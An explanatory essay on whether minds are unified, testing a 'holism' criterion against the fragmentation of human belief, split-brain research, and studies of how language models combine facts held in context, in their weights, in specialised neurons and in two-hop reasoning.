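Suppose a bird learns from the songs around it that a rival has taken over the western hedge, and uses this information when deciding where to sing. The information is also relevant to where the bird should look for twigs, but its nest-building mechanism has no access to it. So the bird keeps flying to the western hedge for twigs, and the rival attacks it every time. Real birds may do better.

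It is much more natural to say that this bird has one poorly connected mind than that it has several. It has one mind because its states of fear and hunger control all of its abilities, even though its knowledge does not. If connected knowledge were necessary for being one mind, the bird would have at least two. There would then be no good way to say which mind is afraid when a hawk appears and the bird stops both singing and building, or whether the bird has four minds if its feeding and its migration are equally separate.

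It is fair for the test to count only relevant knowledge. A bird whose songs carried no useful information about twigs would not be penalized for keeping the two apart. But this makes the test very easy for simple creatures. An animal that knew only two things, neither relevant to the other, would pass without any link between them. We would then learn little from its passing about how well connected its mind was, because it had so little to connect.

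The strict requirement looks wrong, then, even before considering human beings. It would also be hard to apply to people with divided beliefs, such as those Morton admitted to in *Too Little and Too Latent*, and to split-brain patients. A claim about degree is easier to defend. The bird that cannot use its own knowledge about the hedge has a less unified mind than one that can, even if both birds have exactly one mind.

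### Whether the test is circular

In 2022 the psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued that encapsulation makes sense only relative to a central agency. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to a viewer who knows they are equal, shows why someone might think so. Describing the visual system as cut off from what the viewer knows requires treating the viewer as separate from the visual system. If the whole mind consists of mechanisms, it is not clear who that viewer would be.

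The holism test treats the absence of encapsulation as a sign that a system is one mind. If nobody can identify encapsulation without first assuming a central agent, then anyone who applies the test has already assumed what it is supposed to establish.

Jonathan Egeland defended the debate about modularity against their criticism in 2024. In any case, encapsulation can be defined without mentioning an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot access information stored elsewhere while it processes its inputs. "Elsewhere" can mean in another mechanism. An investigator can ask whether information in one store affects the output of another mechanism without deciding whether either, or anything else, is in charge.

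This definition does need a boundary, because "elsewhere" means outside something. The encyclopedia's discussion of the McGurk effect shows that whether a system counts as encapsulated can depend on where the boundary is drawn. When people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". If hearing and sight are separate systems, hearing has used information from outside and is not encapsulated. But there may be a single system for perceiving speech that takes in both sounds and lip movements. In that case, all the information came from its own inputs, and it may be encapsulated.

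Some apparent counterexamples to modularity are harder to explain by redrawing a system's boundaries. When people see one flash of light and hear two beeps, they report seeing two flashes. According to the encyclopedia, there is no plausible specialised system that would use both visual and auditory information here. So there can be evidence for or against a boundary, and where to draw it isn't just a matter of preference.

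The holism test still risks being circular, because an investigator seems to need to know which system "it" refers to in "everything it knows" before starting. An electrician can find out which sockets in a house share a circuit, without knowing beforehand, by switching off one breaker and seeing which lamps go out. An investigator could likewise change one stored fact and see which of the answers produced nearby change with it. This avoids the circularity as long as the investigator starts from stored information rather than from what a single subject knows. The drawback is that stored information also includes the contents of telephone directories and locked filing cabinets.

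### A rough measure, and where to draw the boundary

A simple score makes the problem easier to see. It is only an illustration, invented for this purpose, and not an established measure. For any answer that a system gives,

score = (stored facts that do change the answer) / (stored facts that ought to change it)

If ten stored facts should change an answer and six of them do, the score is 0.6. An investigator could test whether a fact changes the answer by removing only that fact and asking the question again.

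In a hypothetical delivery office, Ann and Ben work at separate desks and never speak. A customer asks Ann whether a parcel will arrive on Friday. Ann knows six facts that ought to affect her answer and uses them all. Ben knows four others, and ten more are in a locked cabinet that nobody opens.

| Boundary around | Facts that ought to change the answer | Facts that do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
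| Ann | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Ann and Ben | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Ann, Ben and the cabinet | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |

Ann gives the same answer for the same reasons in every row, and only the boundary changes. Anyone could give any system a perfect score by drawing the boundary around only the facts that affect an answer, so we cannot tell from the score alone how many minds there are.

The change in the score is more informative. The score falls from 1.0 to 0.6 when the boundary expands to include Ben, which suggests a gap between him and Ann. If they started talking, and nine of the ten facts then affected Ann's answer, the pair's score would rise to 0.9 and the gap would nearly close. But Ann and Ben would still be two people, for the same reason that the chess players are.

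Removing facts one at a time can also mislead. Ann may have read about a closed bridge in two separate notices. If she forgot either one, the other would lead her to the same answer, so both would seem to have no effect. Or two facts may matter only together, such as that the parcel is on van 3 and that van 3 has broken down. To catch every such case, an investigator would have to test combinations. Ten facts form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size, and that total roughly doubles with each additional fact.

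In practice an investigator could test only a sample of the relevant facts, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the ten facts were drawn at random from thousands, a score of 0.6 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.88 for the true share.

The word "ought" raises a harder problem, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant. The astronomer with the wrong carbon model was right, given that model, to ignore the tree rings. An investigator would count this as a failure only if they judged relevance by the correct model rather than by the astronomer's own beliefs.

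A high score doesn't require good judgment. A gullible man who changed his mind at every new fact he heard would score very well, since everything relevant would affect his answer. The score partly measures isotropy, which means that any fact can matter, but it doesn't measure the Quinean ability to weigh a theory against a whole system of beliefs.

Where to draw the boundary depends partly on why someone is asking. A manager who wants to know whether Ann did her job should draw it around Ann, who used everything she knew. The customer has more reason to care about the whole office, because Ben, at the next desk, knew four facts that should have changed the answer.

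## How far human beliefs are connected

Nobody expects Ann to use what only Ben knows, because they are two people. But an ordinary adult is the standard example of a single mind, so if ordinary adults fail the holism test, either the test is too strict or people are less unified than they seem.

### Which way Nassau Street runs

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), described three beliefs he had once held about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. A street that close to east–west and a railway that close to north–south must be at least 50 degrees from parallel (90 − 20 − 20), so any two of the beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

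Lewis explained that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railway, and both contained his belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never reasoned from both at once.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, fills in how someone with these beliefs might behave.

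| Where he is | Beliefs he uses | Where he points for north |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | The street runs east–west, and the railway is parallel to it | At right angles to the street |
| On the train | The railway runs north–south, and the street is parallel to it | Along the tracks |

The street and the tracks are in fact parallel, so the two directions he points in are 90 degrees apart. But he still gets from the street to the tracks, or back, by walking at right angles to whichever one he starts from.

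Egan argues that a single list of all three beliefs would describe him badly. Someone who thought Princeton had an impossible layout might choose directions at random or start reading about strange geometries. The man in Egan's example behaves as if he had a sensible map, but a different one in different places. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin of a person steering by an atlas, one page at a time.

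When Lewis put the three beliefs together, he changed his mind at once and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. Until then he had failed the holism test on this subject, because his belief about the railway should have affected his belief about the street but didn't. Yet nobody would say that he had two minds until he noticed the mistake.

### Beliefs in separate stores

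Lewis's explanation has grown into a general theory called fragmentation, according to which people store their beliefs in separate sets and do not consult them all at once. Each set is fairly consistent, and different questions or situations activate different sets.

A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut the power. He went upstairs to turn on the computer and check his email instead. He knew that the computer needed electricity and would have said so if asked. Christopher Cherniak imagined a more dangerous case, in which a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol holds a lighted match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* notes that Cherniak sometimes described the separate stores of belief as "mental files".

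What a person can remember also depends on how the question is asked. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack whose neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Elga and Rayo compare his memory to a telephone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number.

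Elga and Rayo propose describing a person with an access table, which lists the information available to that person in each kind of situation. In their example, Jack's table has one row for questions that give him a name and another for questions that give him an apartment number. The table doesn't specify what in Jack's brain makes different information available for each kind of question, and they say its rows need not correspond to modules.

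Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores. They reject the view, which they attribute to both Quine and Fodor, that beliefs form a single web in which a change anywhere can affect everything else. On their account, a person normally revises one store at a time and may keep copies of the same belief in several. They suggest that people open a new store in each new place, so a word someone learns in a café is stored under the café's name.

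Several experiments support them. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people 13 messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. According to the fifth message, cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started. The sixth corrected this, so neither could have caused the fire. After ten minutes on another task, the participants answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. Ninety percent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas, with answers such as "burning paint". Yet more than 90 percent remembered the correction when asked about it.

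Another experiment asked people to guess facts they were unlikely to know, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Some participants guessed again immediately, and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the improvement was larger after the delay. Suppose the right answer is 30 percent and someone guesses 38 and then 20. The guesses are wrong by 8 and 10 points, but their average, 29, is wrong by only 1. Averaging helps because the errors partly cancel, which would be surprising if the person had used the same information both times.

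In a third experiment, Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people memorise 20 objects and later learn a second set. They reminded some people of the first session just before teaching them the second set. When these people tried to recall the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first set when recalling the second. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the reminder reopened the first store, so the new objects went into it.

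### Poor searches and missing steps

All these results also fit a mind that searches a single store imperfectly. Someone who recalls only a few facts about airports each time will recall different ones after three weeks, and so make different errors. In 2011 Per Sederberg and colleagues reproduced Hupbach's one-sided mistakes with a computer model that links objects to the settings where people learned them and has no separate stores.

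Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that cues explain these cases well enough. A person who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". A picture of an octopus may bring to mind facts about octopuses but none about spiders, even if the same memory system holds both. Someone could therefore have inconsistent beliefs about the two animals for years without any division between those beliefs. Norby also suspects that describing beliefs as fragmented only restates what it is supposed to explain. If a fragment is "active" whenever its beliefs guide a person's behaviour, then saying that someone acts on a belief because its fragment is active explains nothing.

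Bendaña and Mandelbaum partly concede the point in a note. They say that, for their purposes, having two databases but being able to use only one at a time is not importantly different from having one database and being able to reach only half of it. They add that they have no idea how to find out whether bad organisation or a bad search is the cause.

Another reply is that Lewis retrieved the right beliefs but hadn't yet done the reasoning. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out that his beliefs that the street runs east–west and that the railway is parallel to it together imply that the railway does not run north–south. Elga and Rayo and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defend versions of fragmentation in which a fragment includes everything that follows from it. If they are right, there should have been situations in which Lewis denied that the railway ran north–south,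 but perhaps there were none. He may have had all three beliefs in a single system and never given them the attention needed to work out what followed.

A simple machine, adapted from one of Stalnaker's, shows how this could happen. One part detects whether a first number is odd or even, and another part does the same for a second number. Together they have enough information to determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't report this until someone adds a third part that compares their results. The machine fails because it lacks this step, not because of how it stores its information.

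In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz also thinks fragmentation is too crude. Chess players often fail to see that a move will let their opponent checkmate them in two moves. If someone explains the sequence to a player, the player learns nothing new about the rules or the position. Schwarz observes that people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and a division into separate stores of beliefs doesn't explain why the number matters.

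Sometimes people seem not to connect their beliefs only because they never held one of them. Levy's *Belief and the failure to act or infer* discusses a survey in which 4 percent of Americans appeared to be swallowing bleach to treat or prevent COVID-19. A later study found no such people once it excluded those who gave absurd answers, such as that they had died of a heart attack, and those who had ticked the wrong box or swallowed something by accident. Levy adds that many real beliefs have very little content. Someone may accept that all life has a common ancestor but have no idea what follows from this, and so reason about animals as if it were false. Counting all such cases as failures to connect beliefs would make people look more divided than they are.

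The psychologist John Morton, who doubted the integrity of his own beliefs, took a position between the two sides. He agreed with Fodor that human belief is isotropic, and joked that reading Fodor's book could conceivably affect what one ate for lunch. But he denied that human belief is Quinean in practice. He saw no reason to think that people consult everything directly relevant when they form a belief, let alone everything indirectly relevant. He also cited an experiment by Debra Bekerian and John Bowers in which the conditions of recall influenced which of two contradictory beliefs people used.

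The evidence supports Morton. The participants in the warehouse experiment could recall the correction and use it to answer some questions, so it was not completely isolated. But many of them did not use it to answer the questions to which it was most relevant.

### General thinking in particular places

Fodor also expected neuroscientists to find specialised brain areas for perception and language but not for central thought. He reasoned that if any belief may have to affect any other, the connections must run in all directions, so no fixed piece of wiring would stand out as the place where thinking happens.

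This would have been a problem for researchers who study thinking through brain damage. Goel and Grafman (1993) explain in *Modularity and the Possibility of a Cognitive Neuroscience of Central Systems* that these researchers look for injuries that remove one ability and spare another, which amounts to looking for modules.

The neuroscientist John Duncan has since identified a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and top of the brain, that become more active when almost any task gets harder. He calls it the multiple-demand network. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher tested it with easier and harder versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic, holding information in memory and ignoring misleading information. They analysed each person's brain separately, because averaging brains can make neighbouring regions look like one. The same small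 areas responded to difficulty across the tasks, and they often lay right beside areas with much narrower functions.

A 2010 study of brain injuries by Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Among 80 people with damage to different parts of the brain, those who had lost more of this network did worse on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, even after the researchers allowed for the total size of the injury.

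So at least part of the machinery for general thinking has a definite location, which counts against Fodor's prediction but not against his view that belief is holistic. A telephone exchange can occupy one building and still connect any telephone to any other. Goel and Grafman make a similar distinction between modules in a computation, which depend on restrictions on the flow of information, and modules in a mechanism, which depend on how its physical parts affect one another. They conclude that Fodor's argument has a very narrow scope and that neuroscientists need not worry about it.

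The network also doesn't show that Fodor was right about holism. Its regions help with a range of tasks, including arithmetic and memory, but scans of their activity don't show which of a person's beliefs can affect which others. The same caution applies to specialised neurons in a language model.

### When surgeons cut the connection

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others studied patients who had had this operation. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If the researchers briefly flashed a word on the left, a patient would typically say that he had seen nothing, but could use his left hand to pick out the object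 the word named.

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. From a set of pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow had affected his choice of the shovel but not his belief about why he had chosen it.

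Some information still passes between the hemispheres after surgeons cut the corpus callosum. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. Both could report whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in view, using speech or either hand. But they couldn't tell whether an object on the left matched one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. Gazzaniga and others replied that the hemispheres may share information by other means, for instance when one starts a small movement that gives the other a clue.

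*Full inter-hemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) reports that patients with only part of the splenium, the back of the corpus callosum, left showed no signs of disconnection in their behaviour and kept widespread links between the activity of the two hemispheres. On the traditional view, different parts of the corpus callosum carry different kinds of information and the splenium carries visual information, so these patients should have been able to compare sights across the hemispheres but not, for example, what each hand was feeling.

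A companion study, *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy*, used tasks involving touch, spatial vision and language. Patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut did well when one hemisphere could do the task alone and badly when the task needed both. A patient who had kept part of the splenium, less than a centimetre according to a summary for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, did well on all the tasks.

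These groups are small. One set of scans covered two patients with partial cuts and three with complete ones, according to an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. In later work by the same researchers, also presented to the society, some networks for sensation and movement still seemed to be joined after a complete cut, although the patients' behaviour showed that their hemispheres were disconnected. Activity in two regions can rise and fall together because both receive the same input, so the behavioural tests are better evidence that information crosses between the hemispheres.

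The split-brain tasks measured whether patients could combine information from both sides. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, presents the result more broadly, as a discovery that a few fibres can unify consciousness. For the holism test, the finding about combining information is more useful because it suggests that two large stores can work as one through a narrow link, as long as the link can carry whatever is relevant.

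### How many minds a split brain contains

Sperry thought that each disconnected hemisphere had its own conscious mind. Pinto holds that one conscious person receives two streams of perception and can't compare them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence, because split-brain patients are too divided in experiments to have one mind and too well coordinated in daily life to have two.

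Christof Koch has argued that evidence from these patients supports integrated information theory, on which consciousness belongs to whichever system integrates the most information. The theory implies that if a surgeon cut the fibres one at a time, a single consciousness would at some point abruptly become two. The connections between beliefs needn't change so suddenly, because each lost fibre might only make it a little harder for some facts to pass between the hemispheres.

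On the holism test, a patient with a complete cut is clearly less unified than other people, but perhaps not by much. He learned most of what he knows, such as his name and where he lives, before the operation, and both hemispheres may have a share of it. The experiments keep a fact on one side by showing it for only a fraction of a second, but outside the laboratory he moves his eyes, so both hemispheres soon receive information about the same scene. On the illustrative score used for Ann and Ben, he would lose marks for facts like the snowy scene and keep them for nearly everything else.

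Whether he is responsible for his actions is also a separate question. If he signed a contract with his right hand, few courts would release him from it on the ground that his right hemisphere had not agreed.

### A version of the test that people can pass

Being one mind can't require using every relevant belief whenever a new one is formed, because nobody would meet that requirement. Lewis would have failed it while he lived with his contradictory map, as would Egan's friend on the way upstairs and most of the people who read about the warehouse.

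A weaker version requires only that any belief could come to bear on any other. But unless it specifies how, any two people who could talk to each other, like Ann and Ben, would also count as one mind.

One way to draw the line is to allow only prompts that leave out the missing fact. If a friend had stopped Lewis on Nassau Street and asked which way the railway ran, the question would have contained nothing about north or south, but it might well have made him notice the contradiction. But asking Ann where the van is would not give her anything that only Ben knew, and asking the split-brain patient what was in the picture on the left would not enable him to mention the snow.

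Jack falls in between. The number 23-H doesn't remind him of his neighbour's name, but he would recognise "Beatrice Ogden" as correct if someone suggested it, which Ann could not do with a fact that only Ben had. People connect some of their beliefs unprompted, some after a question and some only after a strong hint, so the test is better for measuring how unified a system is than for deciding whether it is one mind.

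## How a single language model connects what it knows

Jack could say where Beatrice Ogden lived but not who lived in 23-H, and language models have failed in a similar way. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models usually couldn't answer questions that started from B. But when the same sentence is in the text a model is working on, the model can usually answer in either direction. So how well a model connects a fact with others depends partly on whether it learned the fact in training or has it in the current text.

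### The text and the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. It draws on two stores of information, its context and its weights. The context is all the text so far, including the user's question, any documents that came with it, and whatever the model has already written. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted and that stay the same while the model answers. If someone pastes a bus timetable into a conversation, the timetable is in the context. If the model can say that Paris is in France without help from the text, that information is in the weights.

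Each token passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a set of artificial neurons, which then works on the result. For every token, the attention part computes three lists of numbers. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at this point, the key describes what kind of information a token offers, and the value is the information itself. The formula is

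Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because d is large. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

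Suppose the text is "bridge closes Friday" and the model has reached the third word, whose query is (2, 0, 2, 0). Here d is 4, so √d is 2. This example uses a single number for each word's value, though real values are long lists.

| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 | 10 |
| closes | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 | 20 |
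| Friday | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 30 |

The output is 0.936 × 10 + 0.047 × 20 + 0.017 × 30, or about 10.8. "Bridge" largely determines it, but the other words also affect it. If the value for "closes" were 120 instead of 20, the output would be about 15.5.

Since e to any power is positive, softmax never gives a word a share of exactly zero. Any earlier word, whatever its subject, can therefore affect the next one, which is the kind of access that isotropic belief requires. (Some models limit certain layers to recent text to save computation.) Checking the earlier words also takes relatively little computation, because the model compares each new query with each earlier key only once instead of testing every combination of facts as a truth table would.

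A model can have access to a word and still make little use of it. If one relevant word has a score of 4 and 10,000 others have scores of 0, the relevant word gets only about 0.5 percent of the total attention. With a score of 15, it would get 99.7 percent. So to solve the relevance problem in a long text, training has to produce queries and keys that give high enough scores when one fact matters to another.

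The model has no similar way of scanning its weights. A fact stored there affects the answer only if the activity in some layer retrieves it.

### Specialised neurons

Different neurons may do different kinds of work, even if any word in the text can affect any later one. Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for such a division in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (weights) on 46 tasks from four domains, chosen to match known networks in the human brain: 8 tasks on language, 20 on formal reasoning such as arithmetic and computer code, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning.

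Each task consisted of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers. For example, one problem said that Ali had just won a competition and the other that Ali had just lost, and the model had to say how Ali felt. The researchers gave every neuron a score for its importance to the task:

score = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × (effect of the neuron's activity on the answer)

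A neuron scored zero if its activity changed a lot but had no effect on the answer. For each task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

They then measured how far the sets for different tasks overlapped, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 457 neurons in the first case and about 117 in the second. When a computer sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps, the groups closely matched the four domains.

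Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by interfering with the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain (points) | Fall on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
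| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The figures also overstate how essential the neurons are, because the researchers gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the other problem in the pair, which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. When they set the neurons to zero instead, in one of the models, the fall within formal reasoning was 6.2 points rather than 32.9. It was still much larger than the fall in other domains.

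In one demonstration, researchers asked a model what would happen to a rubber band left in a hot car. When they switched off its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they switched off its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote good English but reached the wrong conclusions.

Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary, which might have explained the overlaps. So Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. It solved both problems in 77 percent of the language pairs, but in just 3 percent of the formal pairs, 5 percent of the physical pairs and 9 percent of the social pairs. Its scores on these three kinds of reasoning were below the 25 percent expected from guessing because it tended to give the same answer to both problems. Its neurons were divided between language and reasoning, but not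 clearly divided among the three kinds of reasoning. Every model saw the same vocabulary, so vocabulary alone can't explain the finer divisions in the larger models. Han and colleagues conclude that these divisions depend on being able to solve the problems. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from that of size.

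The division between domains is also sharpest among the most important neurons. When the researchers kept the top 5 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them, so all four domains share much of this larger set.

These findings fit two of Fodor's nine marks of a module, since the abilities depend on particular circuits and damage can impair one ability while largely sparing the others. They don't show that the neurons are encapsulated. If a text says that Ali always lies about what things are made of, that Ali says a ball is rubber, and that someone drops it, then the physical question of whether the ball will bounce depends on a social fact. Neurons for physical reasoning could be highly specialised and still respond to Ali's dishonesty, because attention can bring that information to them from anywhere in the text. None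 of the 46 tasks was designed to test whether they do.

Han and colleagues expect the domains to interact. Their example is predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which might require using logic to eliminate suspects, understanding motives and judging a bullet's path. They think separate neurons keep these computations from interfering with one another while the model uses them all.

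Some models have specialised parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several sets of neurons, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency, since the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert works on one token at a time, within one layer. One expert might process the word "nursery" while another processes "flooded", and the next layer's attention can then combine the results. Ann and Ben, in the delivery office, could reach conflicting conclusions about the parcel, but experts can't disagree in this way because they have no aims, keep no record of the conversation, and don't reach conclusions of their own. All the experts contribute to a single prediction of the next token.

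### Combining two facts without writing anything down

A simple way to test whether a model can connect two facts is to ask a two-hop question, where it needs the answer to one question to answer the next. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers usually require the model to answer immediately, so that it can't write down "86" and then use it.

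In early tests, language models were poor at combining facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could repeat each fact but did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born. A small model was right about 20 percent of the time when only one of the two facts was invented and it had already learned the other. It recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time, so it would have scored about 64 percent if it had combined the two facts whenever it recalled both.

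One possible reason is that information moves up through the layers in a fixed order, but two results count against this explanation. If a model works out who Russ's spouse is in layer 20 but has stored her birthplace in layer 10, it is too late to look the birthplace up. If facts were spread evenly among the layers, they would be in a usable order about half the time, and the models scored far below half. Balesni and colleagues also put the facts in the right order by training the lower layers on the marriages and the upper layers on the birthplaces, and this made almost no difference.

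How a model stores a fact seems to matter more. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial set of facts. The model learned every fact, but it could use a fact as the second step of a two-step question only if that fact had served as a second step in its training examples. Their explanation is that when the model learns a fact by itself, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word, so the upper layers never learn to look up a second fact from the first step's answer. When the researchers made the upper layers reuse the lower layers' weights, the model could combine facts it had previously failed to combine.

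Reusing layers isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that both a standard model and one with repeated layers answered almost no questions whose linking item, the equivalent of Hay, had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Some models succeeded when the researchers passed the linking item to the second round as if it were a new word in the text. But when they trained such a model to predict every token, as developers train ordinary language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and later fell.

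Larger models do much better with facts they learned in their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested questions like the one about Tesla, choosing facts that were unlikely to appear together in the training text. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answered 60 percent. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9 and 34 percent. (Gemini's developer interface offered no way to turn reasoning off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores.)

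Gemini scored higher when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, it scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and 18 percent on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute.

The same model scored 89 percent when it only had to add two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). It can look up both at the same time, so retrieving them is easier for it than using one fact to find the next.

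In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how models connect facts given in the context with how they connect facts stored in their weights. They built chains of real facts, such as a film, its director and the director's year of birth, and used a chain only if the model could answer every step. In one condition, the model had to rely on its weights. In another, the prompt stated the facts using invented names, so that the model couldn't use facts from its weights, and included 16 similar chains as decoys. The three main models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

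All three models combined two facts correctly 100 percent of the time when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64 percent of the time when the facts were in the weights. Longer chains were harder in both conditions. With six facts, the models scored 4 to 29 percent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from the weights alone. They scored 36 to 71 percent when the prompt gave the six facts with the real names, which let them use both sources.

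The holism test doesn't require an instant answer, so these scores don't count as results on it. The woman who heard about the burst pipe needed a few seconds and several intermediate thoughts to reach the budget. When Balesni and colleagues let their models write out the steps, the models answered most of the questions they had failed. Writing "Russ is married to Hay" copies the name from the weights into the context, where the model can use it for every later token, so the text works rather like a global workspace.

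An instruction to think step by step doesn't mention Hay or Showing, so it gives the model no more help than the friend's question would have given Lewis on Nassau Street. By that standard, the two facts belong to one connected body of knowledge, unlike Ann's facts and Ben's. But a two-hop question such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?" names both steps the model needs to take, whereas nobody told the woman that a flooded nursery might be relevant to a vote.

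### Changing one fact and checking the others

A stricter test is to change something the model knows and see which other answers change. Developers often make such changes by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little more on new examples. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studied this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A typical test would teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then ask who the head of state of that person's country is.

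The models repeated the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time. But without writing out steps, they correctly answered only about 30 percent of the 213 questions that depended on a new fact. They had correctly answered 51 to 54 percent on the same chains with the original facts. Many of the wrong answers were just the new fact, such as "Japan".

Shi traced the failure to the middle layers, where a model needs to have identified the country before it can look up anything about it. Fine-tuning had trained the model to produce the word "Japan" near the end of its processing, but in the middle layers, the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" still produced activity closer to the old country in most cases. In one experiment, Shi recorded a model's activity as it processed the new country's name in a neutral sentence, then copied that activity into the middle layers. This change alone raised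 one model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 54 percent. So the model could look up a fact about the country if it started from the right one.

Shi then added a training term that penalised the difference between the two patterns of activity. After this, the models answered 62 to 71 percent of the questions, more than they had with their original knowledge. They could now use the new facts as easily as the old ones, so the earlier failure came from how fine-tuning had stored the new facts, not from a permanent barrier in the model.

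The frame problem is also about which beliefs should stay the same. Someone who learns that one friend has become Japanese doesn't start to doubt everyone else's nationality. But after ordinary fine-tuning, one of Shi's models could still answer only 42 percent of the questions it had previously got right about other people or things in the same category. With the new method it could still answer 66 percent, so it lost about a third of the correct answers it should have kept.

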